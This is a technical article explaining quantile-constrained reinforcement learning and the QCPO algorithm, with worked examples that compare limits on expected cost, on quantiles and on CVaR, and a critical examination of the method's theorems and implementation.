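# Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning and the QCPO Algorithm

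## Limits on expected cost, on CVaR and on the chance of exceeding a threshold

Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning (QCRL) is a method for training a software agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the probability of an unacceptably high total cost below a chosen level. Jung, Cho and colleagues proposed the method and an algorithm that implements it, Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2022).

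In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over the randomness in the agent's actions and the environment. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

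Many tasks also have requirements that nobody wants to trade freely against reward. A serving robot, for example, should reach its tables quickly without running into people. An engineer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would have to choose its size. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that tuning the penalty can require too many resources, while fixing it in advance can produce an unsafe policy or make the task too hard to learn.

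The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two sides apart. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the discount factor, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a separate cost function $c(s,a)$, which in QCRL is never negative. Running a policy from a starting state produces a cumulative cost

$$X=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t).$$

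The cumulative cost $X$ is random because the agent's choices and, often, the environment's response are random. Each policy therefore produces a distribution of cumulative costs. To constrain the policy, a designer has to summarize that distribution as a single number and set a limit on it, and the choice of summary matters a good deal.

### The three constrained problems

Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected return and $d$ for the largest cumulative cost that the designer regards as acceptable. Most work on constrained reinforcement learning limits the mean:

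$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[X]\le d.$$

A smaller body of work limits the Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), which for a continuous distribution is the average cost in the worst fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of cases:

$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon_0}(X)\le d.$$

Jung and colleagues limit the outage probability, a term from telecommunications for the chance that a system fails to meet its requirement. Here it is the chance that the cumulative cost exceeds $d$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest value the designer will tolerate:

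$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(X>d)\le\varepsilon_0.$$

A common way to solve such problems is to add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For the limit on the mean, the agent maximises $V(\pi)-\lambda(\mathbb{E}[X]-d)$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost is penalised. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it when the expected cost is below $d$, so nobody has to choose the right weight beforehand.

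The mean is popular because constraining it requires little change to existing algorithms. Expected cumulative cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same gradient calculation works for both, as Li, Ruan and Geng (2024) observe in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. But the mean gives almost no information about the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, high-cost episodes. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average.

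Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a small driving task in which a car can reach its goal by either of two paths. Path 1 has a lower mean cost than path 2 but a longer right tail, and it is more likely to produce a cumulative cost above 10. An agent that considers only expected cost prefers path 1, which is the more dangerous choice if exceeding 10 is catastrophic.

A limit on the mean also doesn't put a useful upper bound on the outage probability. For example, if $d=15$, a policy whose cumulative cost is 15.1 in 99% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean cost of about 14.95. It satisfies the limit but exceeds the threshold in 99% of episodes.

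### Why a limit on the probability is a limit on a quantile

Jung and colleagues found the outage probability too awkward to build a training objective from directly, so they rewrote it. The $u$-quantile of the cumulative cost is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $u$:

$$q_u=\inf\{x \mid \Pr(X\le x)\ge u\}.$$

In finance, this quantity is called Value at Risk (VaR). The rewritten constraint is $q_{1-\varepsilon_0}\le d$. With $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, it requires the 90th percentile of cost to be at most the threshold $d$.

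The limit on the quantile and the limit on the outage probability are equivalent by the definition of the quantile. If the outage probability is at most $\varepsilon_0$, then $\Pr(X\le d)\ge 1-\varepsilon_0$. The $(1-\varepsilon_0)$-quantile is the smallest number that satisfies this inequality in place of $d$, so it is at most $d$. Conversely, suppose the quantile is at most $d$. The cost is at most the quantile with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_0$, so it is also at most $d$ with at least that probability. The probability of exceeding $d$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_0$.

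The two constraints admit exactly the same policies for any cost distribution, smooth or not, although later steps in QCRL require a smooth one. Rewriting the probability constraint as a quantile constraint is useful because a quantile, unlike a probability, is measured in units of cost. It may therefore be possible to express the quantile, at least approximately, as a sum of the costs that the agent collects at each step.

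### One cost distribution under all three limits

The differences are easy to compute for an exponential distribution, which is determined by its mean $m$. The chance of exceeding a value $x \ge 0$ is $e^{-x/m}$, and the $(1-\varepsilon_0)$-quantile is $m\ln(1/\varepsilon_0)$. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) show in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* that CVaR is this quantile plus the mean.

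Set $d=15$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, so that $\ln(1/\varepsilon_0)\approx 2.303$. The limit on expected cost allows any mean $m$ up to 15. The quantile limit requires $2.303\,m\le 15$, or $m\le 6.51$. The CVaR limit requires $3.303\,m\le 15$, or $m\le 4.54$. The table shows the cost distribution of a policy with the largest mean cost allowed under each limit.

| Limit imposed | Mean cost | 0.9-quantile | CVaR | Outage probability |
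|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 15 | 15 | 34.5 | 49.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.9-quantile at most 15 | 6.51 | 15 | 21.5 | 0.10 |
| CVaR at most 15 | 4.54 | 10.5 | 15 | 0.037 |

When the cost is exponentially distributed and its mean equals the threshold $d$, the chance of exceeding $d$ is $1/e$, or about 37% of episodes, whatever the value of $d$. The CVaR limit is stricter than intended. For the same kind of cost, its outage probability is always $\varepsilon_0/e$, so a designer who sets $\varepsilon_0$ to 10% gets 3.7%.

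The unused allowance matters because, as Jung and colleagues note, an agent that is allowed to incur more cost can generally earn a higher return. A policy with mean cost 4.54 is safer than the designer required and probably earns less reward as a result.

Setting the other limits to give exactly the desired 10% depends on knowing the cost distribution, which changes during training. If the cost is known to be exponential, the mean can be limited to 6.51, or the CVaR limit can be applied to the worst 27% of cases instead of the worst 10%. For non-negative costs in general, Markov's inequality bounds the outage probability by the mean divided by $d$. Guaranteeing 10% from the mean alone would therefore require an expected cost of at most 1.5, less than a quarter of 6.51.

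### CVaR as a sufficient but stricter condition

CVaR is at least as large as the quantile for any cost distribution, not only the exponential one in the table, because it averages the costs in the tail that begins at the quantile $q_{1-\varepsilon_0}$, and all of these are at least $q_{1-\varepsilon_0}$. So a policy with $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon_0}\le d$ also has $q_{1-\varepsilon_0}\le d$, and hence an outage probability of at most $\varepsilon_0$.

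A policy can satisfy the outage constraint without satisfying a CVaR limit at the same threshold. For example, an exponential cost with mean 6 exceeds 15 in about 8% of episodes, which is within the 10% allowance, but its CVaR of 19.8 exceeds a CVaR limit of 15. Tangri and Calliess describe CVaR as a "safe approximation" of the outage constraint because the policies that satisfy the CVaR limit are a subset of those that satisfy the constraint the designer wanted.

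CVaR is also at least as large as the mean. Kim, Cho and colleagues note in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that CVaR equals the mean when the "tail" covers the whole distribution, and narrowing the tail to the highest-cost outcomes cannot lower the average. With the same $d$, the CVaR limit is therefore the strictest of the three. Neither of the other two limits is always stricter than the other. For exponential costs with $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, the quantile limit is stricter than the mean limit. But a policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining 5% has a mean of 50 and a 0.9-quantile of zero, so it can violate the mean limit while satisfying the quantile limit.

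### What each measure leaves out

That last policy illustrates the standard concern about quantiles. Suppose another policy has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 16 in the other 5%. With a threshold of 15 and a permitted outage probability of 0.1, both policies satisfy the QCRL constraint, because it doesn't depend on how far a cost exceeds the threshold.

CVaR separates them, though the calculation needs some care because these costs are not continuous. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that for discrete distributions CVaR is not simply the average of the outcomes beyond the quantile. The general definition is

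$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon_0}(X)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_0}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In effect, CVaR averages the cost over exactly the worst 10% of the probability. Half of that 10% consists of high-cost episodes and half of zero-cost ones, so CVaR is 8 for the policy that risks a cost of 16 and 500 for the policy that risks 1,000. A limit of 15 allows the first policy and excludes the second.

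Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. Controller A costs a robot 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Controller B costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a tail probability of 0.3, the Value at Risk is 2 for A and 1.99 for B, so a robot that minimises Value at Risk chooses B, reducing this measure by 0.01 despite a 0.2 probability of a ten-billion-unit cost. The example concerns minimisation, but it also applies to constraints. With a threshold of 1.995 and a permitted outage probability of 0.3, B satisfies the outage constraint and A violates it.

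Bank regulators have moved away from quantiles for much the same reason. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, replaced Value at Risk with expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) in its market risk rules to capture losses in the tail. The committee kept expected shortfall in its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019).

The case for constraining a quantile instead of CVaR is partly statistical. CVaR is an average over the tail, so estimating it well requires accurate knowledge of the tail, where data are scarcest. Sarykalin and colleagues report that quantile estimates are more stable than CVaR estimates, and that CVaR can do worse on new data when the model of the tail is poor. An agent that learns from a limited number of episodes is likely to have a poor model of the tail.

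Jung and colleagues defend the quantile constraint by arguing that the right measure depends on its purpose. In their view, CVaR suits an insurance company setting a premium, because the company needs to know how much the bad cases cost on average. A company building an autonomous car, they say, needs the quantile because it has to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident. Majumdar and Pavone, despite their criticism, concede that limits on a probability suit yes-or-no events such as collisions.

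The defence is sound when crossing the threshold is itself the failure. It is weaker when cost accumulates gradually, as in the QCPO experiments, where a robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it touches an object it should avoid. Episodes with total costs of 16 and 300 each count as one outage. A designer who cares about the difference would have to add a second constraint, or use CVaR and accept the lost reward.

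### Earlier work on the same constraint

Reinforcement learning research had considered the outage constraint before 2022. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues treated both the CVaR limit and the outage limit, which they called a chance constraint, the usual engineering term. They drew the same distinction between the two, recommending Value at Risk where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR for financial problems in which rare losses may be very large.

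Their method for the chance constraint uses the fact that a probability is the expected value of an indicator, a variable equal to 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy, the gradient of the outage probability is

$$\nabla_\theta\Pr(X\ge d)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{X\ge d\}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

(They count a cost exactly equal to $d$ as a violation, which makes no difference for continuous costs.) The algorithm runs a batch of complete episodes, or trajectories, under the current policy and averages the bracketed term over them. It then updates the policy to reduce cost and violations, and it raises $\lambda$ if the share of violating episodes exceeds $\varepsilon_0$ and lowers it otherwise. The gradient estimate is unbiased, and Chow and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to a locally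 optimal policy.

The drawback is that the algorithm needs a lot of data. It updates the policy once per batch, and the constraint contributes a single yes-or-no signal per episode, which doesn't show which steps caused a violation. When violations are rare, most episodes contribute nothing to the constraint's part of the gradient. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample trajectories in one experiment, where a buyer decides when to accept a fluctuating price. Jung and colleagues and Li and colleagues both criticise the trajectory-based approach as sample-inefficient.

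Because gradients estimated from long trajectories can have high variance, Chow and colleagues also developed actor-critic versions, in which a learned estimate of future cost (the critic) guides changes to the policy (the actor). These versions add the cost so far to the state, so the agent can act on how much of its allowance remains. This matters because the best policy under a CVaR constraint can depend on the cost already incurred. For CVaR, one version updates the policy at every step. For the chance constraint, the agent incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ at the end of any episode that has used up its allowance, and updates still happen only after the episode ends.

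Jung and colleagues describe this earlier work as a trajectory-based CVaR method, which leaves out its chance constraint and actor-critic algorithms. They present QCRL as the first work to provide a state-based policy gradient for the quantile, which gives the agent a signal at each step, rather than as the first to use the constraint. They built it for deep neural networks, whereas Chow and colleagues had analysed finite sets of states and linear critics. WCSAC, a deep-learning method from 2021, had limited CVaR by assuming that costs follow a Gaussian distribution. No comparable method existed for the quantile, largely because the standard policy gradient theorem applies to expected sums, and a quantile is not an expected sum.

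## Turning a quantile into a sum of costs that a policy gradient can use

The policy gradient theorem works for expected cost because expected cost breaks up one step at a time. If $C(s)$ is the expected cumulative cost from state $s$, then

$$C(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)+\gamma C(s')\big],$$

where the average runs over the next action $a$ and the next state $s'$. An algorithm can therefore score an action by its advantage, $c(s,a)+\gamma C(s')-C(s)$, which measures how much the action adds to expected cost compared with the policy's usual behaviour. Multiplying each advantage by $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and averaging over the states the policy visits gives the gradient.

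Quantiles don't average in this way. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely first actions, A and B, with no immediate cost and no discounting. The cumulative cost that follows is exponential, with mean 5 after A and mean 10 after B. The 0.9-quantiles of those later costs are 11.51 and 23.03, which average 17.27. The 0.9-quantile from the start is the $x$ that solves $\tfrac12e^{-x/5}+\tfrac12e^{-x/10}=0.1$, or 17.67. The gap can be much larger. If the later cost were always 0 after A and always 100 after B, the two quantiles would average 50, but the 0.9-quantile from the start would be 100.

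Jung and colleagues looked for an additional cost $\tilde c_u(s,a)$ that would repair the relation, so that

$$q_u(s_0)\approx\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\{c(s_t,a_t)+\tilde c_u(s_t,a_t)\}\Big].$$

If $\tilde c_u$ does not itself depend on the policy, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected sum and the theorem applies to it.

### The exact gradient and an earlier algorithm

A quantile does have an exact gradient. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be the probability that the cumulative cost is at most $x$ under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $f$ be the corresponding density. Differentiating the identity $F(q_u(\theta);\theta)=u$ gives

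$$\nabla_\theta q_u(\theta)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta)}{f(x;\theta)}\bigg|_{x=q_u(\theta)}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which a policy change alters the chance of staying below the current quantile. Dividing by the density converts that rate into units of cost. In the example, raising the probability of B lowers the chance of staying below 17.67 at a rate of 0.1416. The density there is 0.01146, so the quantile rises at a rate of 0.1416 / 0.01146 = 12.36. Choosing B in 51% of episodes instead of 50% therefore raises the quantile by about 0.12.

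Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, built a deep-learning algorithm, QPO, on this formula. Their paper appeared in January 2022, months before QCRL. QPO maximises a quantile of reward and has no constraint. It keeps a running estimate of the quantile, moving it up or down according to the share of episodes that finish below it, and adjusts the policy more slowly using

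$$-\mathbf 1\{R\le q\}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $R$ is the episode's total reward and $q$ the current estimate. The density is positive, so leaving it out changes the length of the update but not its direction. In an extended version, Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain that a single episode cannot give an unbiased estimate of the quantile gradient, because the formula contains the unknown quantile.

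Jiang and colleagues already had a policy gradient for a quantile, so the QCRL abstract's claim to be the first to tackle the policy gradient problem for quantiles must be read more narrowly. Their method, QPO, gives every action in an episode the same yes-or-no score, as does the trajectory-based method of Chow and colleagues. QCRL tries to give each action its own score.

### A weighted relation between neighbouring quantiles

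Write $q_u(s)$ for the quantile of the cumulative cost from state $s$, and $F_s$ and $f_s$ for its distribution function and density. For the total from $s$ to land exactly on $q_u(s)$ after an action costing $c(s,a)$, the cost from the next state must equal

$$z'=\frac{q_u(s)-c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The first theorem in the QCRL paper weights each step by the density at this target:

$$\mu=\frac{f_{s'}(z')}{\gamma f_s(q_u(s))},\qquad
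\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mu\{c(s,a)+\gamma q_u(s')-q_u(s)\}\big]\Big|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}R.$$

The weight $\mu$ is an action's frequency among the episodes whose cost equals the quantile, divided by its usual frequency. In the example, the weights are 0.51 for A and 1.49 for B. The agent picks B half the time, but B accounts for about 75% of the episodes whose cost is 17.67.

The weighted relation comes from a linear approximation. The values $F_{s'}(z')$ average to $u$ over the possible next steps, so the differences $F_{s'}(z')-u$ average to zero. Because $F_{s'}(q_u(s'))=u$ at every next state, each difference is the change in $F_{s'}$ between $q_u(s')$ and $z'$. Treating $F_{s'}$ as a straight line between these two points replaces each difference with $f_{s'}(z')(z'-q_u(s'))$, which gives the relation.

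The constants $R$ and $\epsilon$ come from two assumptions. The boundedness assumption limits the one-step difference $|c(s,a)+\gamma q_u(s')-q_u(s)|$ to $\gamma R$. It also requires the cost at which $F_s$ equals $F_{s'}(z')$ to lie within $R$ of $q_u(s)$. The smoothness assumption requires the average slope of each state's distribution function, from its quantile to any point within $R$ of it, to lie between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times the density at the quantile, with $\epsilon$ below one half.

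The smoothness assumption is hard to satisfy. For an exponential cost, it can hold only if $R$ is less than about 0.87 times the mean. The two-action example would need an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.82, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Since the weights average 1, rearranging the relation gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mu\{c+\gamma q_u(s')\}]$ as an estimate of the quantile. This estimate is 20.09, which is further from the true value of 17.67 than the unweighted estimate of 17.27. Jung and colleagues say in their appendix that smoothness holds when the distribution function is continuous and has no point masses, but the exponential costs meet those conditions and still don't satisfy the assumption.

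The proof also needs slightly more than the stated assumption, because it uses the next state's density at the target $z'$, while the assumption concerns the density at that state's own quantile. If one of the two next-state densities had a narrow peak at the target and the other had a narrow dip there, the average slopes would barely change, but the weights could move from 1 and 1 to nearly 2 and 0, and the bound would fail. Requiring each density to be nearly constant within $R$ of its quantile fixes this.

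### The additional cost

Moving the weight into a separate term gives the additional cost of the second theorem:

$$\tilde c_u^\pi(s,a)=(\mu-1)\,[c(s,a)+\gamma q_u(s')].$$

In the example, $\tilde c_u^\pi$ is $-5.65$ for A and $+11.30$ for B. It is positive if an action is over-represented among episodes that land on the quantile, and negative if the action is under-represented. Applying the relation repeatedly from the first state turns the quantile into an expected sum of $c+\tilde c_u^\pi$, with an error of at most $\epsilon R/((1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma))$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the bound for a single step.

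From here on, Jung and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, so the state and action fix the next state. They first show that the quantile is close to the expected cost under a distorted policy, which picks each action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)\mu$. This would fail with random transitions, because the weights would distort the environment's probabilities as well as the agent's. The additional cost doesn't seem to need this assumption, because averaging $(\mu-1)[c+\gamma q_u(s')]$ over the possible next states gives a function of $s$ and $a$, and the same repeated substitution still works.

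The distorted policy is hard to differentiate, which is why the paper turns to an additional cost. But $\tilde c_u^\pi$ still depends on the policy through the quantiles and densities. The third theorem deals with this by freezing it at a nearby policy $\pi'$, in practice the policy before the latest update:

$$\Big|q_u(s_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\{c+\tilde c_u^{\pi'}\}\Big]\Big|\le\frac{\epsilon R}{(1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma)}+\frac{C_u}{1-\gamma}\delta.$$

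Here $\delta$ bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies at every state. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant $C_u$ comes from a third assumption, that the additional cost changes by at most $C_u$ times the largest KL divergence. With the cost held fixed, the policy gradient theorem applies.

### Close values, different slopes

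Bounding the error in a quantity does little to limit the error in its slope, and a policy gradient uses the slope. For the example, the table shows how fast each expression rises with the probability of B, starting from one half and holding later behaviour fixed. Readers can reproduce the table from the exact slope and the advantages alone. The figures are calculated from the formulas and are not results that Jung and colleagues report.

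| Expression | Slope |
|---|---|
| Exact quantile | 12.36 |
| Weighted formula, with weights that change with the policy | 11.44 |
| Weighted formula, with the additional cost frozen | 28.46 |
| Advantage in the QCRL appendix | 11.12 |

Freezing the weights causes nearly all of the error. As B becomes more likely, its weight falls, which offsets much of the rise in the weighted formula. The frozen version leaves out that effect, and its slope is more than twice the true one.

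The QCRL appendix uses a different advantage. The main text has $c+\tilde c_u+\gamma q_u(s')-q_u(s)$, which equals $\mu\{c+\gamma q_u(s')\}-q_u(s)$. In the appendix, the weight multiplies the whole difference:

$$\mu\,\{c(s,a)+\gamma q_u(s')-q_u(s)\}.$$

Jung and colleagues justify the switch by showing that both versions have the same average under the old policy. But they differ by $(\mu-1)q_u(s)$, which varies with the action, and subtracting a term from an advantage leaves the gradient unchanged only if the term is the same for every action. In the example, this difference accounts for 17.34 of the slope.

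The switch nevertheless improves the gradient. When the policy changes only at state $s$, the exact formula gives each action the advantage $(u-F_{s'}(z'))/f_s(q_u(s))$. Linearising this with the straight-line approximation behind the first theorem gives exactly the appendix advantage. That advantage has the right sign for every action, since it is positive when the chance of exceeding the target from the next state is above $1-u$ and negative when it is below. Li and colleagues, who later estimated the gradient by sampling, criticise QCRL's additive term as a biased approximation of the quantile, but the bias in the update itself depends heavily on which of the two advantages the algorithm uses.

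### Why the additional cost cannot be frozen safely

The third assumption explains how the frozen formula could appear to have the right slope. KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small policy change, so a step one tenth as large produces about one hundredth of the divergence. If KL divergence bounds the change in additional cost, the derivative of that cost must be zero.

This can be shown without calculus by dividing the path between two policies in a smoothly parameterised family into $n$ equal steps. The KL divergence of each step is at most a constant divided by $n^2$, so under the assumption the total change in additional cost is at most a constant divided by $n$. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, the total change is zero. The assumption therefore holds only if the additional cost never depends on the policy, but freezing was meant to solve the problem that it does.

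The example violates it, because no finite $C_u$ is large enough for every step. Raising the probability of B from 50% to 51% lowers B's additional cost by 0.230 with a KL divergence of 0.00020, so $C_u$ must be at least 1,150. Raising it to only 50.1% lowers the additional cost by 0.0229 with a divergence of 0.0000020, which requires a $C_u$ of about 11,400.

A bound based on the square root of the KL divergence would be more plausible. But the error from freezing could then be proportional to the size of the policy change, just like the improvement the gradient is supposed to measure. The third theorem would therefore no longer support using the gradient of the frozen expression.

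### The improvement condition

The fourth theorem concerns the full objective, $L(\pi)=V(\pi)-\lambda(q_u(s_0)-d)$. Let $\hat L$ be the approximation that the algorithm maximises, built from the old policy's advantages for reward and for the quantile with its frozen additional cost. If $\pi_{\text{new}}$ maximises $\hat L$ minus a KL penalty, then

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}})-L(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge \hat L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat L(\pi_{\text{old}})-\tilde C_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}-\tilde C_2\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

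Jung and colleagues call the last term the approximation loss. An update is guaranteed to improve the true objective only if the gain in $\hat L$ exceeds both the KL penalty and this loss.

This condition is hard to meet. In the proof, $\tilde C_2=\lambda R(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $10{,}100\,\lambda R$ when $\gamma=0.99$. Even with $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is about $102\,\lambda R$. Smaller updates reduce the possible gain but not the loss, so the theorem cannot certify the small steps that QCPO takes. The problem with the third assumption also affects the theorem through $\tilde C_1$.

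### Contact costs and random goals

The 0/1 contact costs in the QCRL experiments don't satisfy the paper's assumptions as written. An episode of 1,000 steps can produce only finitely many cumulative costs, so the distribution function is a step function and has no density. If the robot might finish without touching anything, the distribution also has a point mass at zero. The paper also assumes that the distribution function is strictly increasing over all non-negative costs, but a discounted sum of 0/1 costs with $\gamma=0.99$ can't exceed 100.

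A smooth curve may still be a reasonable approximation when many different totals are possible, particularly away from zero. QCPO always has a density to use because it fits a Weibull curve to the upper tail. But the theorems bound errors for the true distribution and don't account for the error in the fit. Two of the three environments in the main experiments also place each new goal at random, which violates the assumption of deterministic transitions.

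### Tracking the remaining budget

QCRL needs the straight-line approximation because it uses the next state's own $u$-quantile. The exact calculation needs the target $z'$, which is the original quantile minus the cost already incurred, rescaled for discounting. In the example, $z'$ is 17.67 after either action. That value is the 97th percentile of cost after A and the 83rd after B, but QCRL uses the 90th percentile after both.

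Exact methods for quantiles keep track of this extra information. The value function in *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) depends on both the state and the quantile level. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes a procedure from Hau and colleagues that accounts for the rewards received along the way. After receiving reward $r$, the agent changes its target from $z$ to $(z-r)/\gamma$, then finds the quantile level at the new state that matches the new target.

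The same idea gives an exact per-step gradient. If $z_{t+1}$ is the budget left after step $t$, repeated use of the one-step relation for $F$ yields

$$\nabla_\theta q_u(s_0)=-\frac{1}{f_{s_0}(q_u(s_0))}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,F_{s_{t+1}}(z_{t+1})\Big].$$

This requires neither deterministic transitions nor an additional cost, but the algorithm has to learn the probability of staying within budget for every combination of state and remaining budget.

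In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026), Lu and Yi follow this route for problems with finitely many states and actions. They build a table of violation probabilities indexed by state, remaining budget and time. Each entry is the average of the entries for the possible next states, with the current cost subtracted from the budget. The final entries are 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, they round the starting budget down and each cost up, and reserve an allowance for costs beyond the last step. A policy that satisfies the rounded constraint therefore also satisfies the original one.

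When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them from samples and fill in the table using the worst probabilities consistent with the data. They tested the method on a simulated power network with a battery, allowing a 15% chance of excessive line overload. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, their method found the best policy in the deterministic class they considered in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. A method that instead limited expected cost, tightly enough to guarantee the same 15%, reached 4.455 with a million samples per pair and produced no policy in any test with 10,000 samples or fewer.

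The table can become very large because it needs an entry for every budget level at every state and time. Lu and Yi also assume a planner that can search the certified policies. They show that finding the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

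## How the QCPO algorithm works

QCPO adds cost quantiles and a Lagrange multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each policy update small. Jung and colleagues built it on code that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) released with *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, a paper on limits on expected cost.

In each training round, QCPO first runs the current policy for 12,000 steps, which is 12 episodes if all of them reach the 1,000-step limit. It splits this experience into 120 sequences of 100 steps, makes eight passes over them to update its neural networks, and then discards them. A main training run lasts five million steps, or about 417 rounds.

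The policy and the estimates of reward and cost share a base network of two 512-unit layers followed by an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM also receives the previous action, reward and cost, so the agent could learn to track the cost it has already incurred. However, training on 100-step sequences gives it little direct practice at remembering a collision from several hundred steps earlier.

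The simplest estimate is the expected return from each state, $V_\phi(s)$. As in ordinary PPO, QCPO fits it by reducing the squared distance to the sampled return $G$ that followed:

$$L(\phi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s)-G)^2\big].$$

### Learning 25 quantiles of the cost

For cost, the network outputs 25 quantiles for each state, at levels 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and so on up to 0.98. QCPO learns them by quantile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than errors in the other. If $x$ is the observed cost minus the estimate, the loss at level $u$ is

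$$\ell_u(x)=(u-\mathbf 1\{x<0\})\,x.$$

At $u=0.9$, an estimate one unit too low has a loss of 0.9, and an estimate one unit too high has a loss of 0.1. As the estimate $q$ increases, the average loss changes at a rate of $\Pr(X\le q)-0.9$, so the loss is smallest when 90% of costs are at or below $q$.

QCPO doesn't need complete episodes for this. It treats the 25 quantiles at the next state, taken from an older copy of the network, as 25 equally likely future costs. Comparing each of them with each quantile at the current state gives 625 errors per step:

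$$\delta_{ij}=c(s,a)+\gamma\,q^{\text{old}}_{u_j}(s')-q_{u_i}(s).$$

The algorithm minimises the average quantile loss over these errors, using a version of the loss that is quadratic near zero. The quadratic part makes training smoother but shifts the estimates slightly away from the true quantiles. This step doesn't rely on the linear approximation behind the additional cost, because whole distributions, unlike single quantiles, can be combined exactly from one step to the next.

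A second loss pulls the average of the 25 quantiles towards the sampled cumulative cost, since a distribution's quantiles average to its mean. With only 25 levels this is approximate, so the two losses conflict slightly. For an exponentially distributed cost, for example, the exact quantiles at these levels average 98.6% of the mean.

For a target outage probability of 0.1, QCPO needs the 0.90-quantile, which is one of the 25 outputs. For a target of 0.2, it needs the 0.80-quantile, which lies between the outputs at 0.78 and 0.82. Jung and colleagues don't say how to obtain it, though interpolation would be one simple way.

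### A Weibull curve for the tail

The weight $\mu$ in the quantile advantage is a ratio of probability densities, and a list of quantiles doesn't directly provide a density. QCPO therefore fits a smooth curve, the Weibull distribution, to the upper tail:

$$\Pr(X>x)=e^{-(x/\beta)^\alpha}.$$

The scale $\beta$ and the shape $\alpha$ are network outputs that vary by state, with $\alpha$ limited to values between 0 and 4. Jung and colleagues motivate the curve with the large deviation principle, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. When $n$ is large, the average of $n$ independent random quantities exceeds a level $x$ above the mean with probability roughly $e^{-nI(x)}$, where $I$ is the rate function. Similar results hold for averages along a Markov chain with finitely many states.

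The rate function for a cumulative cost is hard to find, so Jung and colleagues assume it has the form $(x/\beta)^\alpha$ and learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The large deviation principle doesn't imply this form, because it doesn't require the rate function to be a power of $x$. The principle also concerns averages over ever longer sequences, whereas a discounted cost depends mostly on the next few hundred steps.

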